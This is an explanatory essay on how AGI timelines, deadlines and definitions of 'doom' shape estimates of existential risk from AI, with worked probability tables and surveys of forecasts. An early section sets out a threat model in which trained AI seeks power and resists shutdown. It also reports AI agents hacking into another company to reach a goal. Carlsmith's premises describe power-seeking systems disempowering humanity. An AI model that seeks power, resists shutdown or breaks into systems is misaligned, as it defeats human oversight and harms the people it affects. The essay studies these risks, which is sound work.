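# How the chance of AGI arriving soon affects the size of existential risk from AI

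## What P(doom) means and what it leaves unsaid

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers, executives and journalists usually give it as a bare percentage. Suppose Anna and Ben both say 10%. Anna means that if anyone builds AI as able as skilled humans, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe soon afterwards. Ben means there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, whether or not such AI has been built. If both think human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and that weaker AI poses no danger of this kind, then Anna's estimate implies about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and Ben's implies about a 20% chance if human-level AI is built. Ben therefore thinks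 the technology is twice as dangerous as Anna does, even though they gave the same number.

To compare people's P(doom) figures, a listener needs to know the outcome each person has in mind, the deadline, and the condition, if there is one. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) takes the first two requirements from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who found that many experts forecast too vaguely to be held to account. (Tetlock's work also drew attention to *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.) The condition matters more for P(doom) than for most forecasts because the catastrophe depends on a technology whose arrival date is in dispute.

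### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some authors instead use the term *transformative AI*, which they define by its effects, as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence* is AI far beyond human ability. A person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives, including the possibility that it never does. Someone who says "AGI around 2035" is giving the middle of their timeline. They may also see a 20% chance of *early arrival*, meaning AGI by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that AGI never arrives.

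A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another occurs. The evening before a flight, a traveller might think she has a 3% chance of missing it, but an 80% chance if the railway cancels her train to the airport. These beliefs are consistent because the railway rarely cancels that train. *Conditional risk* is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI given that AGI arrives at a stated time. *Total risk* is the probability of such a catastrophe by a stated date, averaged over all the dates AGI might arrive and the case where it doesn't arrive. Ben gave a total risk. Anna gave a conditional risk, but only a rough one, because she did not say when she imagined AGI arriving.

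*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, an outcome that people might survive. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and nobody knows whether it would last months or decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about the speed of this change. It measured from the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than AGI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after that point, and a 60% chance for thirty years after it.

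*Background risk* is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AGI. Some people include it in their P(doom) without saying so. The LessWrong forum post *P(doom | no AGI) > 0* (hadad, 2026) reverses the usual condition that AGI arrives (the vertical bar means "given"). hadad argues that if the world stopped all AI development, researchers might still work out within 10 to 20 years how to make mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), and a terrorist group or rogue state might later release it.

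### Why AGI might cause a catastrophe

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what aims a system has picked up. Whatever those aims are, more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action would probably help the system achieve them. A capable system might therefore try to gain control and prevent people from switching it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this argument requires neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine, but adds that not every capable AI need seek power. If such a system planned, persuaded and wrote software better than people do, and ran as many copies at once, people might be unable to stop it. A small-scale case of AI pursuing a goal by forbidden means occurred in the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI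 hacked into another company to solve a problem, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A person could also use AI to make a biological weapon, or governments and firms could hand over so many decisions that humans can no longer take them back.

Sceptics question the steps by which a misbehaving AI would cause human extinction. In the Scripps News article *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, said that building a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction. Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree with the sceptics, arguing that evidence for one step does not support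 the entire pathway, and that an argument for extinction has to explain why scattered populations would all fail to survive or adapt. Extinction is therefore harder to establish than takeover, and anyone who gives a single figure for "doom" has to decide which it covers.

### Outcome, deadline and condition

There is no agreed definition of which outcomes count as "doom". Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future for good but may still live in comfort. *Disambiguating Doom* also lists the death of billions, which humanity could survive. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Permanent disempowerment is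 an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though ordinary speakers often do not count it as one.

In one small forum poll, the organiser asked people to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. Of the 21 who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment. The same poll asked for the chance, given AGI, of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and separately for the chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median answer to each was 15%. A person who held both median views would report a P(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending only on whether they counted disempowerment as doom. The poll shows that people who follow the subject closely do not share a definition, but it had too few respondents, all of them volunteers, to show how common each definition is.

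Estimates of P(doom) can differ by much more than a factor of two because people count different outcomes as doom. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 LessWrong essay by Isaac King, imagines two people who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. One counts disempowerment as doom and says 90%, while the other does not and says 5%. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed the podcast host Prakash Narayanan, who gave a 5% chance that every human body will have been replaced by a silicon one by 2050, but put P(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". These answers are consistent only if he does not regard the replacement of all human bodies as doom. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, points out that preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment plausibly call for different measures, so the distinction also matters in practice.

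The deadline attached to a P(doom) estimate can change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade", so by about 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times article says "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the claim as "by 2030". The Canadian newspaper L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, keeps the ten years but credits the figure to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The same percentage is a far more alarming claim when it covers about four years instead of ten.

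Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on the deadline. Harford reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting and Tetlock takes part. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Adding a deadline made much less difference in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A separate group, asked the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Researchers may place nearly all the danger within a century, or they may have expressed a general level of worry and paid little attention to the wording.

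Other answers in the survey favour that less flattering reading. A third group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from human inability to control AI. This cannot be more probable than AI causing such an outcome in any way, yet the group's median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question.

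The condition an estimate assumes is the hardest of its specifications to recover afterwards. Many respondents in the same survey also answered a question that told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (the survey's stricter version of AGI) will exist at some point. They gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. If most of the danger comes from AI that powerful, assuming it will exist should raise the estimate, but the mean was lower than for the question without that assumption. The format may explain some of the difference, since respondents had to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome. Even so, it isn't safe to treat an average from one such question as conditional risk and an average from another as total risk.

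A poll at Harvard University had the opposite result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers, given before the event began, to a version of the extinction question that included a parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded". The median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The organisers list the added condition as one possible cause of the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a different answer format and two more years of AI progress. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

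Only some published figures are explicit on all of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI responsible for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. That is a total risk with a stated outcome and date. The paper also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10–25% in interviews. These executives may be several times more worried than Metaculus users, but the percentages alone don't establish this, because the executives may have had in mind a broader outcome or a world in which AGI exists.

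### Where the expression came from, and the complaint against it

A Boston programmer first used the term "p(doom)" in 2009, according to a New York Times article that L'Express cites. In a LessWrong comment about predictions of the end of the world in general, not about AI, the programmer wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term stayed within a small community until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly about AI. Hubinger's post then brought it into mainstream news.

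L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, with popularizing the expression, but he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability given a particular course of action, and that people with the same number may hold wildly different models of the world. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly objects that people treat the figure like a constant of physics, though effective global regulation might lower it a great deal.

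King's essay contains the fullest version of the complaint. He writes that P(doom) can refer to AI killing everyone within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence does. People disagree about each of these for different reasons. Those who argue about the next ten years may disagree over whether current language models can lead to AGI. Others disagree about takeoff, or about how hard it will be to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend.

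The post about Yudkowsky recommends at least giving two numbers, one for the risk if superintelligence is built soon under present conditions with present techniques, and one for the overall risk. A commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may be too high and listeners will mistake it for a forecast. Another commenter thinks it would be crazy never to give overall figures for AI takeover. But his view is close to Yudkowsky's in that he thinks the numbers most worth discussing are conditional on how the AI turns out and on what people do to reduce the risk.

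Some critics would object to P(doom) estimates even if they were better worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that no validated model supports any of these figures, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to the public. The spread of expert opinion gives them some support. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. An estimate that states its outcome, deadline and condition is still a guess, but stating them lets a person check whether her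 guesses are consistent and see how her total would change if she expected AGI sooner or later.

That exercise raises the question of how much the chance of AGI arriving by 2030 adds to the total risk, compared with the chance of its arriving later. If it adds a great deal, a second question is whether people should judge an AI lab's conduct more severely when they think AGI is close than when they think it is decades off.

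## How total risk is built from arrival dates and conditional risk

To see how much early arrival adds to total risk, divide the future into periods in which AGI might first arrive. For each period, multiply the probability of arrival by the conditional risk, then add up the products:

total risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives in the first period, and r₁ is the conditional risk for that period. The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so one of them is "never". AGI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe, so that period has a risk of zero, though anyone who thinks weaker AI systems could cause one can use a higher figure. Anna's implied 5% by 2100 is a version of this sum with only two terms: 50% × 10% + 50% × 0.

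### A worked example

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, who posts on LessWrong as elifland, asked readers how the level of AI risk varies with the date AGI arrives, and gave his own answer, which he labelled exploratory. The first four columns below show his estimate. The last two show the effect of raising the probability of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 50% and reducing the probabilities for later periods in proportion, while keeping all his conditional risks the same.

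| AGI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Points of total risk | Probability after the change | Points after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 5.6% | 3.61 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 | 44.4% | 26.67 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 | 15.4% | 8.46 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 | 13.7% | 6.87 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 | 20.9% | 9.40 |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 | 100% | 55.00 |

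The probability of early arrival has grown more than fivefold, but total risk has risen by less than 5 points. The part of total risk that comes from arrival before 2030 has risen far more, from about 5 points to about 30. For someone with the revised beliefs, over half of P(doom) now comes from AGI arriving before 2030. If she learned that AGI would certainly not arrive by then, and spread the freed probability over the later periods, her total would fall only from 55% to about 49%, and all of the remaining risk would come from later arrival.

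Total risk barely changes because Lifland thinks AGI is nearly as dangerous after 2060 as before 2025. He divides his 50% chance of a good outcome into three routes. He assigns 10 percentage points to alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) being fairly easy, in which case the arrival date hardly matters. He assigns another 20 to success mostly through hard technical work, where he expects extra time to help most. The last 20 depend on both technical work and governance that slows AI development. He is unsure whether later arrival would help with that, because the leading developers might by then care less about alignment.

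Lifland started from an overall guess of about 50% and translated his intuitions into the table, so the total of 50.45% shows that his beliefs are consistent but doesn't independently support the guess. His probabilities for the periods also add up to 100% with no entry for "never", so any chance he gave to AGI never arriving must be part of the 38% for "after 2060". If 10 of those 38 points belonged to "never", his total would be about 46%.

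### Why the gap between early and later risk matters

The small change in Lifland's total follows from a general rule. Let p be the probability of early arrival, E the conditional risk if AGI arrives early, and L the average conditional risk if it arrives later. Leaving "never" aside for the moment,

total risk = pE + (1 − p)L

Now move some probability, d, from later arrival to early arrival. The early term grows by dE and the later term shrinks by dL, so

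change in total risk = d × (E − L)

When probability shifts from later to earlier arrival, total risk changes by the size of the shift times the difference in conditional risk between the two periods. In Lifland's table, the average conditional risk is 60.6% for arrival before 2030 and 49.5% for arrival afterwards, a difference of about 11 points. Shifting 41 points of probability from later to earlier arrival therefore adds 0.41 × 11.1, or about 4.6 points, to total risk.

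If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, changes in timelines don't affect the total risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% for every arrival date has a total of 50%, whether she gives early arrival a 9% or a 50% chance. If she learns that AGI is close, she should expect the danger sooner but keep her total at 50%.

Earlier arrival raises total risk much more if conditional risk falls steeply with time. Suppose the conditional risk is 60% for AGI that arrives before 2030 and 10% for AGI that arrives later, perhaps because researchers will have solved most of the safety problems by then. Raising the chance of early arrival from 9% to 50% then increases total risk from 14.5% to 35%. That is 20.5 points, compared with less than 5 for the same shift in Lifland's case. If the conditional risk were instead 40% for early AGI and 50% for later AGI, the shift would lower total risk by about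 4 points.

The effect of raising the probability of early AGI also depends on which outcome becomes less likely. Suppose a person gives early arrival 9%, later arrival 50% and "never" 41%, with conditional risks of 60% for early AGI and 50% for later AGI. Her total risk is 30.4%. If she moves 41 points from "later" to "early", her total rises by 4.1 points, to 34.5%. If she instead moves 41 points from "never" to "early", it rises by 24.6 points, to 55%, because she has replaced a risk of zero with a risk of 60%. A sceptic who decides that AGI is possible and near should therefore become much more worried, while someone who always expected AGI by mid-century and now expects it by 2030 may have little reason to change her total.

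The rule assumes that conditional risks stay fixed when the arrival probabilities change, which is often unrealistic. A commenter under Lifland's post expected AGI soon, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he was partly imagining strange histories, such as one in which a frightening accident leads to a 15-year ban on AI that ends when North Korea builds AGI. He thought such worlds were more dangerous than one in which AGI was simply hard to build and progress was slow. If he came to believe that progress would be slow, his conditional risk for 2042 should fall along with his probability of early arrival. Anyone who applies the rule has to consider whether the evidence that changed their timeline should also change their conditional risks.

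### How the deadline changes the answer

The same table of beliefs gives a different total risk for each deadline. Calculating Lifland's risk by 2035 and by 2100 requires splitting two of his periods, which he did not do himself. The calculation here assumes that half of the probability for 2030–2040 falls before 2035 and half of the probability for "after 2060" falls before 2100. It also assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after AGI arrives.

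| Catastrophe by | 9% chance of AGI before 2030 | 50% chance of AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| 2100 | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| Any date | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Someone with Lifland's original beliefs could give a P(doom) of 13%, 42% or 50%, depending on the deadline. The deadline also determines how much early arrival matters. Moving 41 points of probability to the years before 2030 adds about 21 points to the risk by 2035, but only about 8 to the risk by 2100 and 5 to the risk over all time. AGI that arrives after a deadline adds nothing to the risk by that deadline, however dangerous it would be, so moving probability from after the deadline to before it has the same effect as moving it from "never". Timelines therefore matter a great deal for risk over the next ten years, but may matter little for risk over the whole future.

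The risk by a given date also depends on the delay between AGI and catastrophe. If a catastrophe came five years after AGI, only AGI that arrived before 2030 could cause one by 2035, and Lifland's original beliefs would imply a risk by then of about 5% instead of 13%.

Published forecasts also rise steeply as the deadline moves out. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated their predictions in teams. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. AI experts gave 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times for 2100, so the groups may disagree partly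 about how soon the danger comes. However, people find it hard to distinguish between probabilities as small as those both groups gave for 2030.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' medians were 6% and 7%. The superforecasters apparently expected most of the danger to come more than 30 years after AGI, so an estimate that stops at 2100 would leave out most of the risk they saw, even if AGI arrived well before then. However, the follow-up question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so some of the increase between 2100 and 2200 may come from other risks.

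### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises that would all have to be true, rather than using a table of arrival dates. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could gain by acquiring power over people.

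Other people have since estimated the probabilities of his premises. Lifland gave his estimates in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and in a later post Carlsmith reported the median estimates of a group of superforecasters as of May 2023. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
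|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
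| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Premises 2–6 multiplied | 7.9% | 46% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's first premise is a timeline estimate, and the other five together give a conditional risk. His total of about 5% (he later raised it above 10%) is therefore the same kind of sum as Lifland's, with two periods, before and after 2070. He gives a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, with a conditional risk of 7.9%. The remaining 35% adds nothing to the total because it falls after his deadline. A reader who is certain that APS systems will become feasible by 2070, but accepts his other estimates, would divide the 5% total by 0.65 and get about 8%.

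Treating the timeline premise as certain thus adds less than 3 percentage points, which is the most that timelines could add with the other premises held fixed. Disagreement about those other premises can change the total much more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout the chain, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Lifland also gave the timeline premise 65% but reached a total six times as high, because the two differ only on what happens once the systems are feasible.

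Lifland's review also provides a rough check on his table of arrival dates. He predicted there a 35–40% chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070, including ones that do not follow the six premises. In the table, AGI that arrives before 2060 accounts for 33 points of total risk, and the years from 2060 to 2070 would add a few more. His 50% with no deadline is therefore compatible with his 35–40% by 2070, although the difference could be mistaken for a change of mind.

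Nate Soares is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he uses the shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises: APS systems become feasible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives these 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of about 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Soares expects the technology sooner, which multiplies the total by only 1.3, while his higher probabilities for the other two premises multiply it by nearly 13. Still, 15 points of his 23% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe by 2070 come from the possibility that the systems won't be feasible by then, and he told Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

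Unlike Lifland's table, Carlsmith's chain treats every arrival date before 2070 alike. If new evidence moved the expected arrival of APS systems from 2060 to 2029, the first premise would become somewhat more probable, but the later premises would not change unless a forecaster revised them by hand. Carlsmith's own reasoning suggests he would revise at least the third premise. In explaining his 40% for it, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling the objectives of AI systems.

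### Where such chains go wrong

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be "hard" for AI safety, in which case each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, or "easy", in which case each has a 10% chance. Each premise considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%, but the probability that all three hold is 36.5%. If the first premise turns out to be true, the world is probably hard, so the forecaster should raise the probability of the second to 82% and, if that is also true, the probability of the third to 89%.

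Critics call the failure to make such adjustments the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A similar dispute arose over *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which applies a chain of this kind to timelines alone. A commenter objected that the steps, such as cheap AGI and a huge expansion in chip and electricity production, are positively correlated. The reply accepted this but pointed out that the estimates already allowed for it, since the 46% given to the expansion of chip production assumed success in the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower. To refute a chain, a critic therefore has to show that the forecaster adjusted too little for correlation, not just that the steps are correlated.

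Carlsmith acknowledges the danger in his report. He also warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises tends to push the total down. His three-premise version gives the same 5%, but this is weak reassurance, since he deliberately kept his answers consistent across versions. In his exchange with Soares he suggested that the speed of takeoff and the general competence of governments and institutions might link several premises. He was less convinced that timelines are linked to how difficult alignment is, because he saw little reason why a technical problem should be harder just because AGI comes sooner. (Having less time to solve it is a separate matter.)

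The superforecasters' answers suggest how large the effect might be. When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their median answers for the individual premises. Some may have failed to adjust for the earlier premises. But the median of many people's products generally differs from the product of their medians, so a gap could appear even if every forecaster were consistent.

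Lifland objects to framing the argument as a chain that ends in catastrophe, because this prompts the reader to ask how likely one dangerous system is to get through every stage. He would instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which no developer anywhere will release such a system. He thinks the usual framing makes people too optimistic, since many developers would have to be careful or be stopped. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach such a state, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended. The six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as through systems too limited to count as APS, so Carlsmith treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

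Errors also arise when the timeline and the conditional risk refer to different milestones. Carlsmith deliberately set the APS threshold below AGI, and it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He invites readers to substitute their own timeline, or even a different milestone. If a reader replaces his 65% with a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but leaves the other premises alone, the total is about 3%. This is likely too low, because AGI should be more dangerous than the weakest APS systems, so the conditional risk ought to rise, and because the new total omits any catastrophe from APS systems that fall short of AGI.

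The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are compatible, though he questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. The superforecasters also put the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Because that estimate assumes AGI, it should be multiplied by the 40%, which gives a 2.4% risk by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070. Multiplying it by the 80% for APS systems would wrongly double the result.

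## How likely AGI is to arrive soon

Forecasts made in 2026 of the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 range from well under 20% to over 50%. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because forecasters define AGI differently or attach conditions that other people leave out when they repeat the date. Anyone using a forecast as the probability of early arrival when calculating total risk has to check its definition of AGI and any conditions attached to it.

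### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey of AI experts from April and May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under its strict definition, AGI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a similar overall chance and a median date of 2047.

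These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. An 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2039, gives a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). The same calculation gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' estimates reach 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. The survey doesn't give a probability of AGI by the end of 2030, but it must be below 20%, and probably well below, since the chance only reaches 20% in 2039.

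Combining panel medians in this way is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of it arriving by 2039, if it arrives before 2100, at 25%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panellists' own probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%. The institute's question may also make the forecast dates later, because it requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and settling that argument can take years.

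The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey attracted new press coverage after a journal published it. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, for example, leads with the 2047 date. But the researchers answered in October 2023, so their estimates can't reflect anything they have learned since.

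*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2026, Metaculus users' central forecasts were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". A system meets the weaker standard by passing a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The stronger standard adds harder tests, including one that requires a robot to assemble a model car, so the later date is partly a forecast about robotics.

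In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he argues that people should plan for that whole range.

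The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose members include Lifland. It forecasts several milestones short of AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define an *automated coder* as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for it:

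| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI* would arrive before 2028. This is the group's closest equivalent to AGI, and means AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at nearly every kind of cognitive work. The group also expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

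Like the expert panel's dates, the AI Futures dates are conditional. The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, and the November forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone sees a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, they should put the overall probability at 40%.

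The next table compares the forecasts for milestones at or near AGI. It includes Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, reported by Ord, because that forecast gives a fuller distribution than the group's November update.

| Forecast | Milestone | Nearest figure for early arrival | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | About 20% by 2039 | Late 2050s |
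| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI could take over, and doubles the rate of progress | About 20% within five years | 2038 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | "General AI", including robotics | Not given | July 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% by January 2029 | 2030 |
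| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | The same, without a slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | Not given |

### Why the forecasts differ

A looser definition of AGI can move its estimated arrival forward by decades, or into the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small and may not be representative, but the definition probably explains much of the contrast with the expert panel, since doing a wide range of tasks is far less demanding than doing nearly all the tasks in every desk job.

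Wording can affect forecasts even when two definitions seem equivalent. The researchers who gave 2047 as the date for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for when automating every occupation would be technically possible. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. ViveUSA's point that jobs need not disappear as soon as machines can do them doesn't explain the gap, because the question was about what would be possible, not how quickly employers would adopt it.

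Some forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, but Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone could grade this one. Nearly a quarter of the researchers in the Cybernews survey would say it has already come true, but it would be very unlikely to come true under the expert panel's definition.

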